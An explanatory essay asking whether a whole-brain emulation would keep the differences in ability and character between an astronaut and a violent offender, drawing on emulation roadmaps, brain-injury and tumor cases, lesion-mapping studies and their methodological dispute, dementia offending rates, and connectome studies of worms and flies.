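# Whether a digital copy of a human brain would keep the differences in ability and character between people

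## What a brain emulation is and what it would have to carry over

Whole-brain emulation is a proposed technology for copying a person's mind into a computer. A laboratory would scan a particular brain in fine detail and build software that works as that brain does. Writers on the subject call this uploading. The biological person is the original and the running software is a copy, and one original could have many copies. Nobody has yet done this with a human or mouse brain.

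A laboratory might scan the brains of an astronaut and a man who has repeatedly and seriously hurt people, then run a copy of each. The copies might differ as the two people did. For example, the astronaut's copy might stay calm when an alarm sounds, while the offender's copy might lash out when someone insults it. Or both copies might talk, remember and reason like human beings in general but lack the qualities that set the two people apart, because those qualities were lost during scanning or in building the software. Which of these happens matters to anyone deciding whom to copy or what work to give a copy.

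### From a brain to a program

A human brain contains about 86 billion neurons, cells that signal to one another with brief electrical pulses. Most signals cross between neurons at synapses, small junctions where a chemical from one neuron makes the next more or less likely to send a pulse. Experience strengthens some synapses, weakens others, and adds and removes connections. A connectome is a map of the neurons and the synapses that connect them.

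*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025), a survey of the field, divides the work into recording, scanning and modeling. Recording takes place while the brain is alive. Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) covers the whole brain but cannot pick out single neurons. Electrodes and light-based methods can record single neurons, but only a fraction of them. In humans, such detailed recordings are made only in clinical settings and cover very small volumes of tissue.

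After death, technicians preserve the brain with chemicals, cut it into sections that are often tens of nanometers thick, and photograph the sections under an electron microscope. Software then traces each neuron from one section to the next, and people correct its mistakes. The images show the shape of the wiring very well but reveal very little about the chemistry.

Modeling turns these data into a program. Each neuron gets equations, which may describe a simple unit that adds up its inputs and fires at a threshold, or simulate the individual ion channels in the cell's membrane. Each synapse gets a strength and, in better models, a rule for how experience changes it. The builders tune the model until it reproduces the recorded activity, then test it on recordings they held back, or in a simulated body.

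Recordings would cover very little of a human brain, so the builders would have to infer what most neurons do from how they look and connect. If they learn the rules for doing this from other brains, the model would have a typical value in place of any peculiarity that leaves no visible mark in the tissue. These errors would systematically make the copies of both the astronaut and the offender more like the average person.

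### Emulation and simulation

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a technical roadmap from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gives the standard definitions. A simulation matches a system's outward results, while an emulation also reproduces the internal causes and effects behind them, at some chosen level of detail.

Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, trained on one person's diary. The model picks up statistical patterns in the text and can imitate the writer's style and opinions. If asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it will most likely make one up. An emulation would draw on the same memory trace as the writer, or report that there was none. A diary contains too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. Similarly, a model trained on an astronaut's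 mission logs might sound composed in any situation that resembles the logs, but there would be no grounds for relying on it in a new kind of emergency.

Sandberg and Bostrom also define the distinction mathematically. Suppose a system has a state x(t) that changes under an input I by a rule f, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)). Its output is O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system has its own state X(t), rule F and output function G. The second system simulates the first if it gives the same outputs, within a tolerance, when it starts from nearly the same state and receives the same inputs. It emulates the first if F = f as well, allowing for a one-to-one relabeling of the states.

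Brains fit this strict definition badly. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so a tiny difference at the start grows until two runs have nothing in common. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a looser standard, which requires only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. The copy would then behave within the range expected of the original. The offender's copy, for example, should be about as likely as he was to throw a punch in the circumstances of a given evening, but it need not throw the same punch.

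### How much of a person

Sandberg and Bostrom rank success in brain emulation by level. The lowest levels are an inventory of the brain's parts, a complete scan, and a database combining the two, none of which counts as an emulation. The right-hand column below shows how the higher levels apply to the two originals.

| Level | What the emulation achieves | The astronaut and the offender |
|---|---|---|
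| 3. Functional | Basic activity typical of the species, such as slow-wave sleep | Two brains that sleep and wake |
| 4. Species-generic | The full range of human behavior and learning | Two working human minds, neither of them recognizably its original |
| 5. Individual | Activity closer to the original brain's than to any other's, with most memories and skills intact | Two recognizable people |
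| 6a. Social role-fit | Ability to fill a particular social role, and acceptance in it | A copy that can do the astronaut's job and that a space agency will employ |
| 6b. Mind | Subjective experience of the same kind as the original's | Copies that feel what the originals would have felt |
| 6c. Personal identity | Continuation of the original person | Copies that are, or carry on, the two people |

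Level 5 is the first level that requires a copy of the astronaut to differ from a copy of the offender. It is still a lenient standard for this purpose, because the copy only has to resemble the original more than it resembles anyone else. The astronaut's copy could meet it even after losing the steadiness that got her selected. The roadmap's criterion mentions memories and skills but not character. Sandberg and Bostrom concentrate on levels 1 to 5, and they say it is not obvious how far success at those levels would also achieve the higher ones.

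A copy's fidelity is how closely it matches its original on stated tests. Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish fidelity from whether a model is an emulation at all. A model can have the right kind of inner workings to count as an emulation and still match its original poorly.

Nobody knows how much detail an emulation would need to preserve individuality. In 2007 Sandberg and Bostrom's institute held a workshop on the subject, where most participants in an informal poll thought the necessary level of detail lay somewhere between networks of spiking neurons and models that also track chemical concentrations inside parts of each cell. Participant John Fiala thought that capturing what is specific to one brain would require at least a spiking network, and that a full account would probably need the chemistry. Others set a more detailed minimum for individual properties, which included ion channels,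 voltages and the state of the brain's modulating chemicals.

### What sets the two people apart

An ability is something a person can do if she tries, such as docking a spacecraft by hand. A disposition is a tendency to act or feel a certain way in certain situations, such as slowing down under pressure or hitting out when humiliated. Character consists of the dispositions for which people morally praise or blame one another, such as honesty and cruelty. A person's character may not match her abilities or her other dispositions. For example, a cruel person may have superb reflexes and stay calm in a small cabin. A copy could therefore keep the original's abilities but lose some of her character, which would be a problem if the copy had a dangerous job.

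Life history, by contrast, consists of past events, such as the astronaut's flights and the offender's assaults. Their brains contain only the traces those events left in memory and habit.

"Astronaut" and "criminal" are also social labels. A woman with every relevant ability is not an astronaut if her country has no space program or the selectors preferred someone else that year. A man with a violent temper becomes a criminal only if an occasion arises and the law forbids what he does, and he gets a record only if the police catch him. So no brain state alone makes someone an astronaut or a criminal. Even a flawless copy of an astronaut would need an agency to take it on, which is why Sandberg and Bostrom's level 6a includes acceptance. A copy could carry over the abilities and dispositions that helped the person earn the label, though in some people these may be quite ordinary.

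### The argument that the traits would carry over

The case for expecting the two copies to differ as their originals did is a conditional one:

1. The traits in question depend on states of the brain. Injuries and tumors that changed people's conduct bear on this premise.
2. The copy reproduces those states, in whatever detail the traits require. Fruit flies and worms offer evidence on where individual differences sit in a nervous system, and the digitized body of an executed murderer shows how much a scan can record without capturing character.
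3. The copy reproduces the dynamics as well, meaning the way the states give rise to activity and the update rules by which experience alters them. Dopamine drugs that set off compulsive gambling test this premise, and the second too, because they alter conduct by a route that a wiring diagram leaves out.

If all three premises hold, the copy starts with the traits. Little in the inference is open to dispute, so the disagreement is about the premises and how anyone would check the last two in a given copy. Experiments with simulated versions of 1,052 people are relevant to checking them.

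The conclusion also applies only to the moment the copy starts. After that, the copy has experiences of its own, which matters for proposals to select the first upload the way space agencies select astronauts, and for teams of copies in high-stakes roles. The conclusion does not settle whether the offender's copy is numerically identical to him, meaning the same individual, and so guilty of what he did.

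### Mandelbaum's doubts

The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum disputes the second premise in *Everything and More* (2022), where he doubts that a connectome would be enough to reproduce someone's personality, character, intelligence and conscious experience. A connectome omits neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine and serotonin that change how whole circuits respond. In the roundworm *C. elegans*, whose wiring biologists mapped decades ago, every neuron and synapse is subject to them. Drugs can make a person sleepy, tranquil or excited within minutes, probably without altering a single connection. A connectome also omits hormones from the adrenal glands and sex organs. These omissions are significant for the offender's copy, because research Mandelbaum cites links testosterone, cortisol and serotonin to aggression.

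This objection seems right about uploading from a wiring diagram alone, but it is weaker against emulation as its proponents define it. Two of the levels of detail the 2007 workshop favored include modulation states or chemical concentrations, and Zanichelli and colleagues require interacting neuromodulator systems with feedback before they call a model even a "minimal brain emulation". An emulation would also need a simulated body to supply the hormones.

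Mandelbaum foresees this reply and thinks it concedes too much. The attraction of emulation was that engineers could copy a brain without understanding it, and he argues that the smaller the scale of the relevant properties, the more the engineers must know and the more data they must collect. His point about data is well founded. But Sandberg and Bostrom hold nearly the opposite view about understanding. They argue that the physics of small parts is comparatively well understood, while models of whole brain regions demand deep theory. Their roadmap does need a level of detail below which nothing makes a difference to the whole, and they accept that emulation is infeasible if no such level exists.

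Mandelbaum also argues that copies might want nothing and do nothing if only living tissue can have experiences, as some theories hold, and if wanting something involves feeling a certain way. He claims only that the biological theory remains a serious possibility. But he also grants, for the sake of argument, that mental events are physical events. If so, whatever moves the astronaut's hand toward a switch is a physical process, and a model that reproduced that process in enough detail would send the same command, with or without any feeling. The copy might still feel nothing, even if it acted exactly as the astronaut would. Someone who thinks that character includes how things feel from the inside would then say that the copy lacked her character.

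### The field in late 2026

The largest piece of human brain mapped down to its synapses is about one cubic millimeter of temporal cortex, or 0.00007% of the brain. It contains about 16,000 identified cells, and according to the 2025 survey, people had fully proofread 104 of its neurons. No group appears to have completed a mouse connectome either. The largest dense map of mouse brain in the survey also covers a cubic millimeter, with about 120,000 neurons, and current projects aim to map 2 to 3% of the mouse brain. Complete maps of adult brains exist for much smaller animals, such as the fruit fly.

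The estimated cost of mapping a mouse brain has dropped sharply, as Maximilian Schons, who led the 2025 survey, recounts in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research foundation, estimated that imaging would cost $200–300 million and human proofreading another $7–21 billion, and that the work would take up to 17 years. Schons now thinks about $100 million and five years would be enough, thanks to a method that swells tissue until ordinary light microscopes can resolve it, protein labels that give neurons distinct colors, and better tracing software. That is a forecast by someone who wants the work to go ahead, and nobody has yet mapped a mouse brain at that price.

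Only rough figures exist for the human brain. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that correcting the neurons in a whole brain would take roughly 300 billion person-hours, based on the 3.5 hours experts spent on each neuron in the human sample, though automated tracing is quickly reducing the labor. The post also estimates that running one human emulation would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour.

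Computing power is no longer the main limit. In 2024 a group at Fudan University in China used 14,000 graphics processors to run a model with 86 billion neurons, simulating about five minutes of brain activity at 1/120 of natural speed. Schons explains that the model was not a copy of anyone's brain, because the group extrapolated its wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain, and MRI cannot resolve single cells. The group also gave each neuron only about 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the real number. If a person's skills and temper depend on particular synapses, the scan did not record the ones that shaped the author's. The main barrier to brain emulation in general is measuring one particular brain closely enough to know what should go into the model, according to a 2026 review led by Ruohan Zhang of the University of Warwick and reported in The Brighter Side of News' *Creating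 a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem*.

Several current projects use the term "digital twin", but they attempt less than it suggests. Stanford announced one on 2 November 2026. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), the team will train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people, so it will model signals pooled across a group. Other twins represent individuals, but coarsely. The Brighter Side of News' *Digital brain twins link aging and dementia with environmental conditions* describes models of 6,986 people, with 90 brain regions in each model. In a subset of 2,018 people, tuning the model to the person improved its match with that person's scans by an average of 12% over a group model. But according to an article in MedBound Times by researchers who build such twins, most come barely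 closer to the real brain than they would with a random stranger's wiring diagram. Both findings can be true because builders can tune a model to someone's signals without capturing what is distinctive in the wiring.

In May 2026 the Allen Institute, a research organization in Seattle that contributed to the 2025 survey, estimated that full emulations of fruit fly and zebrafish brains were three to eight years away, and a human one probably a few decades. None of these forecasts is about personality. Zanichelli and colleagues include personality in their scale of what a model can reproduce, with a column that runs from no traits to a complete profile, but they say in their preface that the survey does not address whether an emulation would preserve personality.

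## Brain injuries and tumors that changed people's conduct

If character depends on the state of the brain, brain damage should sometimes change a person's character. Since the nineteenth century, doctors have described patients in whom this seems to have happened. These cases are the most direct evidence for the first premise, that the traits a copy would have to keep depend on brain states. However, some of the best-known ones are weaker evidence than their fame suggests.

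### Phineas Gage

Phineas Gage was the 25-year-old foreman of a crew building a railroad in Vermont. On 13 September 1848 he was packing explosive powder into a hole in the rock when it went off. The blast drove his iron tamping bar, over a meter long, through his left cheek and out the top of his skull. The bar destroyed much of his left frontal lobe, the part of the brain behind the forehead. He lived for almost twelve more years.

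Nobody examined Gage's brain after he died, so researchers have had to work out the damage from his skull. They disagree about whether the bar also injured the right frontal lobe. The first imaging studies of famous patients mapped damage to the cortex, the brain's outer layer. Later ones also mapped damage to the white matter, the long fibers that carry signals between distant regions (Forkel, 2022).

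Most of what we know about Gage's conduct comes from John Harlow, the local doctor who treated him. Harlow wrote that Gage's employers had thought him their most capable foreman but would not take him back after the accident. Gage had become fitful, profane and impatient with advice, and he kept making plans and dropping them. His friends said he was "no longer Gage", a remark about his character that doesn't settle whether he was literally a different person. Harlow's description is only a few hundred words long, and he published it in 1868, eight years after Gage died. Henry Bigelow, a Harvard surgeon who examined Gage about a year after the accident, thought he had recovered in both body and mind.

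The early records mention no crimes by Gage, though later writers described him as a drunk and a brute. He drove stagecoaches in Chile for about seven years, which required him to manage a team of horses, keep to a schedule and deal with passengers. Malcolm Macmillan, the psychologist who has done the most to check the sources, argues that a man who still fitted Harlow's description could not have held that job, and that Gage probably recovered much of his self-control within a few years. The case is therefore reasonable evidence that a brain injury can change someone's conduct, but it does little to show that the change is permanent.

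### A tumor that came back

Jeffrey Burns and Russell Swerdlow, neurologists at the University of Virginia, published a case in 2003 with much clearer timing. In 2000 their patient, a schoolteacher, began collecting pornography, including images of children and adolescents. He then made sexual advances toward his young stepdaughter. His wife called the police, and a court convicted him of child molestation. According to *From Neuroscience to Law*, he had no previous record of sexual interest in children.

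The day before his sentencing, the man went to the hospital with a headache. He said he was thinking of suicide and feared he would rape his landlady. He propositioned the nurses, had trouble with his balance, and seemed not to care that he had urinated on himself. A scan showed an egg-sized tumor pressing on his right orbitofrontal cortex, the part of the frontal lobe above the eye sockets.

After surgeons removed the tumor, the man's urges faded. He completed a treatment program that he had failed before the operation and went home to his wife and stepdaughter. About a year later, the headaches returned and he began secretly collecting pornography again. The tumor had partly grown back. Surgeons operated again, and his urges subsided.

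The man's conduct changed four times, each time in step with the tumor, which makes coincidence a much less likely explanation than if it had changed only once. Other well-known cases lack this pattern. Charles Whitman, who killed 16 people in Texas in 1966, had a small tumor pressing on his amygdala, a structure that helps regulate fear and aggression. He died the same day, so nobody could remove the tumor and see whether his conduct changed. *Forensic neuropathology*, a 2026 review, notes that most experts involved thought it impossible to establish a connection between the tumor and the killings.

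The schoolteacher faced prison when his urges first faded, so he had a reason to behave well and to say that he felt better. That motive explains his relapse less well, because he still had plenty to lose when the urges returned. One case isn't enough to show how often such tumors have this effect. Patrick Kelly, then head of neurosurgery at New York University Medical Center, said in CBS News' *Tumor Goes, So Does Bad Behavior* that he had never seen a tumor turn someone into a pedophile, though he had seen tumors make people hyperactive, forgetful or apathetic.

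The case also does not settle whether the tumor created a new desire or weakened the man's control over an old one. Burns thought it might have released urges that already existed, but said that he and Swerdlow did not know. *The Neuroanatomical Bases of Pedophilia* (Joyal, 2023) reviews 64 cases in which people first behaved this way after brain damage, and argues that they look more like general impulsivity or hypersexuality than a true change in sexual interests. If so, the tumor weakened the man's control. Swerdlow said that the man knew what he was doing was wrong and did it anyway.

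### Damage in different places

Gage's injury and Whitman's tumor were in different parts of the brain. In *Lesion network localization of criminal behavior* (2017), Darby, Horn and colleagues tried to explain how lesions, or areas of damage, in such different places could have similar effects. They searched the medical literature for patients with a lesion, a history of crime and a published scan. In 17 cases the timing connected the lesion with the crimes. Fifteen of those patients had no criminal history before the lesion, and the other two stopped offending after treatment. Twelve of the 17 had committed violent crimes, such as assault, rape and murder.

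No single region was damaged in all 17 patients. Nine had lesions in the middle or underside of the frontal lobes, six in the temporal lobes at the sides of the brain, and two elsewhere. Darby and colleagues suspected that the lesions were disrupting a shared network, much as a fault at any of several stations can stop trains on the same line. They tested this with a method known as lesion network mapping, which works as follows:

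1. A researcher traces each patient's lesion from the published scan onto a standard map of the brain.
2. The team takes MRI recordings of 1,000 healthy people at rest and calculates how closely activity at the site of the lesion rises and falls with activity everywhere else in the brain. Two places whose activity is strongly correlated, positively or negatively, count as functionally connected.
3. The team combines the results from the 1,000 people and keeps the strongest correlations, which gives one map for each patient.
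4. The team lays the patients' maps over one another to find regions that appear in all or nearly all of them.
5. The team does the same for lesions that caused other symptoms, to see which connections are specific to the offenders.

All 17 lesion sites were functionally connected to the orbitofrontal cortex and the front of the temporal lobes. They were also connected to regions that become active when healthy people make moral decisions, weigh rewards or work out what someone else is thinking. The team found nearly the same network in 23 other cases where the timing was uncertain, most of them involving prisoners whose lesions doctors had discovered by chance.

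Darby and colleagues inferred each patient's connections from other people's brains, without scanning or testing the patients themselves. The network is therefore a feature of the average brain, and it does not show how these circuits differ between healthy people, such as an astronaut and a man with a violent temper. The researchers also acknowledge that nobody knows whether the patients' moral decision-making was abnormal.

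### The dispute over the method

Lesion network mapping came under heavy criticism in January 2026. van den Heuvel, Libedinsky and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the methodological foundation of lesion network mapping*, point out that every such study draws on much the same table of connections. Let C(i, r) be the average correlation between regions i and r in healthy people. If each of n patients has a lesion in one region, the method amounts to adding up n rows of the table:

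N(r) = C(i₁, r) + C(i₂, r) + … + C(iₙ, r)

N(r) is the score of region r in the final map. When a lesion covers several regions, the method averages their rows first. If the lesions are scattered widely enough, the total resembles the sum of all the rows, which shows only how well connected each region is in general. Van den Heuvel and colleagues found that shuffling lesions at random around the brain often made little difference to the map. For several conditions, including addiction and autism, the shuffled maps correlated with the originals at 0.73 to 0.95.

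Michael Fox, who co-wrote the 2017 study of offenders, and other defenders of the method reply that its last step deals with this problem. A pattern that appears with any set of lesions should also appear in the comparison group, so it should drop out when researchers compare the two. Van den Heuvel does not accept that extra testing can fix a method that draws all its networks from one table. František Váša of King's College London told Askham (*‘Overdue’ debate unfurls over neuroimaging method*, 2026) that he thinks the truth lies somewhere between these two views.

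Darby and colleagues did make this comparison, but with only 63 other lesions, which had caused four other syndromes. *The origins of evil* reanalyzed their 17 lesions using brain activity during tasks instead of at rest. The resulting maps overlapped by at most 29.4%, which suggests that the patients differed considerably, so it is unclear whether the lesions all affect a single network. But the first premise does not depend on the answer, because its evidence is the change in each patient's conduct after the damage.

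### White matter and aggression

A 2025 study looked instead at which white-matter tracts the lesions had damaged. Christopher Filley, who worked on the study, describes it in *Certain Brain Injuries May Be Linked to Violent Crime* (2026). The team compared 17 people from published cases, who had committed crimes only after a stroke, tumor or head injury, with more than 700 people whose brain injuries had caused other symptoms. The tract that the offenders' lesions damaged most often was the right uncinate fasciculus, a bundle of fibers that connects the amygdala with the orbitofrontal cortex.

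This result fits the idea that self-control depends partly on communication between regions that process emotion and regions that weigh consequences. But it probably doesn't independently confirm the earlier work, because each team took 17 cases from a small medical literature and they very likely studied many of the same patients. The 2025 team also had to infer the damaged connections from an atlas of other people's brains.

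Miller, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Lesion network mapping of focal injury-related aggression*, collected 61 cases in which people became aggressive or irritable after a brain lesion, or committed violent crimes. They compared these with 716 lesions that had caused other symptoms. The cases fell into two groups. In 14 cases, the lesions were connected to regions involved in motivation, and five of the patients had committed crimes. In the other 47, the lesions were connected to regions involved in restraint, and 25 of the patients had committed crimes. Most of the aggression in both groups seemed impulsive rather than planned.

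Miller and colleagues used the disputed mapping method, and 29 of their patients had also been in the 2017 study. The two studies also differ on which mental process the damage disrupts. Miller and colleagues emphasize poor self-control, whereas Darby and colleagues found no special connection between the lesions they studied and the regions that support cognitive control. So the evidence that such damage can change conduct is stronger than the evidence about how it does so.

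### Offending in dementia

Published case reports give a distorted picture of how often brain damage leads to crime. Doctors tend to write up a case only if they find a connection, as one expert told the Science Media Centre when the 2017 study came out. A patient with a frontal tumor who keeps behaving normally is unlikely to appear in a journal. Dementia studies avoid much of this problem because researchers can start with everyone who has a diagnosis and count how many offended.

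Frontotemporal dementia destroys tissue in the frontal and temporal lobes. In its behavioral form, the first signs are often changes in conduct, such as tactlessness or a loss of restraint. Another form, semantic dementia, mainly damages the temporal lobes, and patients gradually lose their knowledge of what words and objects mean. In *Criminal behavior in frontotemporal dementia and Alzheimerʼs disease*, a 2015 study led by Madeleine Liljegren, about 37% of patients with the behavioral form had committed crimes during their illness, compared with 27% of those with semantic dementia and about 8% of those with Alzheimer's disease. Other studies have found rates as high as 57% for the behavioral form, though these percentages include shoplifting and traffic violations.

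In *Association of Neuropathologically Confirmed Frontotemporal Dementia and Alzheimer Disease*, Liljegren, Landqvist Waldö and colleagues (2019) repeated the comparison in Swedish patients whose diagnoses pathologists had confirmed after death. According to *Neurodegenerative Disorders in Criminal Offending and Cognitive Decline Among Aging Inmates*, 42% of the patients with frontotemporal dementia had committed crimes, compared with 14.9% of those with Alzheimer's. Repeat offending was also more common in frontotemporal dementia, at 82% compared with 53.3%.

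The Alzheimer's group also had a serious brain disease, so the difference between the groups suggests that the location of the damage matters, and not just being ill. The offenses tend to differ as well. People with Alzheimer's may forget to pay a bill or cause an accident at a confusing junction, whereas theft, sexual offenses and violence are more typical of frontotemporal dementia. Age may explain part of the gap between the groups, since frontotemporal dementia usually begins earlier, when people are fitter and have more opportunities to offend.

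### Most people with brain damage do not offend

Studies that Darby and colleagues cite found violence or crime in only about 9% of people with traumatic brain injuries and 14% of those with frontal lobe injuries. Filley says that many people with damage to the right uncinate fasciculus never commit a violent crime, and that most people who commit crimes have no damage there. Fox said in the Harvard Gazette's *Harvard researchers intrigued by possible link between brain lesions, criminal behavior* (2017) that the predictive value of lesion mapping was still unknown. A critic might conclude that these injuries have little to do with character.

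The low rates show that a lesion in one of these places is not enough to make someone a criminal. But the premise is only that a person's traits depend on the state of the whole brain. Two patients with identical lesions still differ in the rest of their brains. If one was even-tempered before the injury and the other quick-tempered, the same loss of restraint would affect them differently. Darby and colleagues list earlier personality, genes and age at injury among the factors that may matter. They also mention social support, which is outside the brain. A patient whose family watches him closely may never get the chance to offend, however impulsive he has become.

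Most offenders have no such damage, which is a bigger problem for anyone who hopes to copy character. The violent offender in the earlier example probably has no tumor, and neither does the astronaut. Lesions show that destroying or compressing large amounts of tissue can change how someone behaves, but not what makes one healthy person calmer or crueler than another. A region can be necessary for self-control without containing whatever makes one person's self-control better than another's. Those differences could lie in single synapses or in brain chemistry. Evidence from lesions therefore supports the first premise but gives almost no guidance on how detailed a scan would have to be.

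### What this means for a copy

A faithful copy of a damaged brain would include the damage. If a laboratory had scanned the schoolteacher while he had his tumor, an accurate copy would have had the same urges and the same lack of restraint. Such a copy might be hard to build, because a tumor is not part of the brain's wiring. The man recovered after surgery, so the tumor had probably been interfering with tissue that still worked. If the builders modeled his neurons and synapses but left out the tumor's pressure on them, the copy might behave as he did when he was well, which would make it less accurate.

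A laboratory could scan someone who seemed healthy and unknowingly copy early damage from a disease that gets worse over time. *Criminal minds in dementia*, a review that pools earlier studies, concludes that criminal behavior seems to be more common early in dementia, before diagnosis, than in the general population. A copy made at that stage might not decline as the original did, because that would depend on whether its builders had also modeled the disease. Recovery would depend on the model too. If Gage regained his self-control in Chile, he did so by learning with what remained of his brain, and a copy made soon after the accident could do the same only if it learned as he did.

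Errors in an emulation could also act like an injury. Suppose the software that traces neurons misses many of the fibers connecting the astronaut's amygdala with her orbitofrontal cortex. Her copy would then have something like the damage that the 2025 study found in offenders, even though her own brain was healthy. Unlike a typical value borrowed from other brains, a missing connection could make the copy worse than average. The patients' lesions were in many different places, so checking one region would not rule this out.

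Most people with such injuries never offend, so an error like this might well do no harm. It could also be hard to detect. The schoolteacher still knew that what he was doing was wrong, and a copy with a similar fault might remember the astronaut's training, fly as well as she does and give sensible answers to questions about ethics. To find the fault, testers would have to see how the copy behaved when tempted or provoked.

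## Fruit flies and worms: where individual differences sit in a nervous system

To learn why healthy brains differ, researchers need to examine the wiring of several healthy individuals and record how each behaves, because they can learn little about this from injuries. They can do some of this with the roundworm *C. elegans* and the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*, the best-studied animals with complete connectomes.

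Individual flies have lasting dispositions, such as a tendency to turn left or to prefer one smell to another, though neither flies nor worms have character in the moral sense. If researchers can trace these habits to a fly's wiring, that supports the second premise, that a copy could reproduce the brain states on which traits depend.

### Why genetically identical animals make a good test

Suppose a bold fly and a timid fly have different wiring. If they also have different genes, the genes might have changed the wiring and separately changed the flies' hormones, and the hormones rather than the wiring might make one fly bold. Researchers can rule this out by using isogenic animals, which have practically the same genes, and raising them on the same food at the same temperature.

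Any lasting differences must then come from chance events during development or from small differences in experience, which a laboratory can never remove completely. *A neural correlate of individual odor preference in Drosophila* (Churgin, Lavrentovich and colleagues, 2025) mentions the exact amount of food in the container as one possible source of variation.

Such differences might still lie in the body. For example, a fly with one short leg might keep turning to that side. Many isogenic flies favor left or right turns for life, but the preference is unrelated to leg length. To show that a habit comes from the brain, researchers have to link it to a feature of the brain and then test whether changing that feature changes the habit.

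These experiments also indicate how well a laboratory could fill gaps in a scan of the astronaut's brain using her genome or a scan of her identical twin. Filling them this way would lose some of her individuality if animals with the same genes and upbringing still have different brains and habits.

### Eight worm brains

Witvliet, Mulcahy and colleagues used electron microscopes to map the brains of eight genetically identical worms at ages from hatching to adulthood (*Connectomes across development reveal principles of brain maturation*, 2021). A worm's brain has about 200 cells, with about 1,300 synapses at hatching and about 8,000 in adulthood. The team counted two cells as connected if they shared at least one synapse.

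Stable connections were present in every worm and kept the same relative strength throughout life. Others grew stronger or weaker with age in a consistent way. The rest followed no consistent trend and were missing from some of the worms. These variable connections made up about 43% of all connections but contained only 16% of the synapses. In adults, a variable connection had 1.4 synapses on average, compared with 6.6 for a stable one.

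Only two of the eight worms were adults, so the team had very few animals of the same age to compare when separating individual differences from the effects of age. The exact percentages might change in a larger sample. But the team checked whether it had mistaken neighboring cells for connected ones, and concluded that this did not explain the variation.

The overall layout of the brain hardly varied. Nearly the same cells touched each other in every worm, and the worms differed mostly in which of the touching cells had formed synapses. Connections from motor neurons, which drive the muscles, varied least. Connections from neurons that release modulating chemicals varied most, perhaps because those chemicals spread through the tissue, so the exact position of a synapse matters less.

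If the same is true of human brains, tracing errors would do the most damage to the wiring that differs between people. Missing one synapse would often delete a variable connection but barely weaken a stable one. The astronaut's copy could then keep the wiring she shares with other people but lose much of the wiring unique to her.

That loss would matter only if the variable connections affect behavior, and the worm study could not test this because it compared only anatomy. Genetically identical worms have stable individual differences in how they forage, but other researchers found that these differences depend on serotonin. Some of a worm's individuality may therefore come from its chemistry, which a connectome omits.

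### How a fly's wiring affects its path

Evidence from flies connects wiring to behavior much more directly. *A neurodevelopmental origin of behavioral individuality in the Drosophila visual system* (Linneweber, Andriatsilavo and colleagues, 2020) describes a few dozen cells called dorsal cluster neurons. Each cell sends a fiber to the opposite side of the brain, where it ends in one of two visual areas, the lobula or the medulla. Neighboring cells compete as the brain develops, and chance plays a large part in which ones reach the medulla. A fly can therefore end up with more of these fibers in the medulla on one side than on the other.

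To see whether this asymmetry affected behavior, the team put flies one at a time in an arena between two identical black stripes. A trench of water kept the flies from reaching the stripes, so they walked back and forth between them. Some flies kept to a nearly straight path, while others wandered widely. The team scored each fly by how far it strayed from the straightest route.

Individual flies kept their walking habits over time. Scores from different days correlated at 0.74 to 0.77, where 1 would mean that the flies' scores kept exactly the same relative positions. The flies did not pass these habits on to their offspring. When the team bred the straightest walkers together and the widest walkers together, the two sets of offspring had the same range of scores.

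After the walking tests, the team imaged the flies' brains and compared 37 features of the neurons with 36 measures of behavior. Flies with more asymmetry in the medulla walked straighter. In the team's first report, the correlation between asymmetry and straying was −0.67 in 103 flies, so asymmetry accounted for about 45% of the variation in straying. Chance would produce a few weak correlations among more than 1,300 possible pairings, but it is very unlikely to produce one this strong.

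To test whether the asymmetry caused the differences in how flies walked or was only a sign of the real cause, the team used a toxin to stop the neurons from sending signals. The flies still walked toward the stripes, though less directly, and asymmetry no longer predicted their paths. The researchers also created asymmetry in the neurons of other flies, which then oriented toward objects better. According to Paris Brain Institute's *Emergence of behavioral individuality in the fly's brain* (2020), asymmetry still predicted how each of these flies walked.

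Together, these experiments are strong evidence that a chance difference in wiring can cause a lasting difference in behavior. They are also encouraging for anyone who hopes to copy individuals, because the researchers could see the relevant fibers with a light microscope and didn't have to count single synapses. But more than half of the variation in the flies' paths remained unexplained, and walking toward a stripe is a far simpler behavior than staying calm in an emergency.

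Bassem Hassan, who led the research, had studied these neurons for years before a colleague happened to find a behavior they controlled. Builders of an emulation could copy every fiber correctly without that kind of knowledge, but they would need it to choose which habits to test, because a copied fly with the wrong asymmetry would still walk, but along a different path.

Some brains differ more dramatically from the usual plan. *Driver lines for studying associative learning in Drosophila* draws on images of over 6,000 fly brains. One brain had two copies of a particular serotonin neuron on one side instead of the usual one. In another, a fiber crossed to the wrong side but still reached the matching area there. Software that used a typical brain to correct its tracing might mistake such oddities for errors and remove them.

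### Why flies prefer different smells

Churgin and colleagues looked for the source of a different habit, a fly's preference for one smell over another. They put each fly in a narrow tunnel with a different unpleasant smell at each end and recorded which end it preferred. Then they held the fly's head still under a microscope and measured calcium in its neurons, which rises when the neurons are active.

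A fly detects smells with receptor neurons in its antennae. These pass signals to projection neurons, which carry them deeper into the brain. The team measured activity in both types of neuron. In other flies, it measured the density of Bruchpilot, a protein at the sites where receptor neurons release their chemical signals.

| What the team measured | Number of flies | Variation in preference explained | Estimate without measurement error |
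|---|---|---|---|
| Activity of receptor neurons | 35 | 3%, no better than chance | None given |
| Activity of projection neurons | 69 | 20% | 46% (plausible range 6–90%) |
| Density of Bruchpilot | 53 | 9% | 15% (plausible range 0–74%) |

The last column allows for noisy measurements and for flies whose preferences shifted during the experiment. The ranges are so wide that they barely narrow down the true figures.

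The result for projection neurons is the more reliable of the two positive findings. The team worked out the relationship in 47 flies, then found that it also held in 22 others tested several weeks later. To check whether the activity reflected the smells a fly had just met in the tunnel, they gave other flies the same sequence of smells without letting them choose, and found no sign that it did. The Bruchpilot result is weaker because it was not statistically significant in the 31 flies that the team had set aside for testing.

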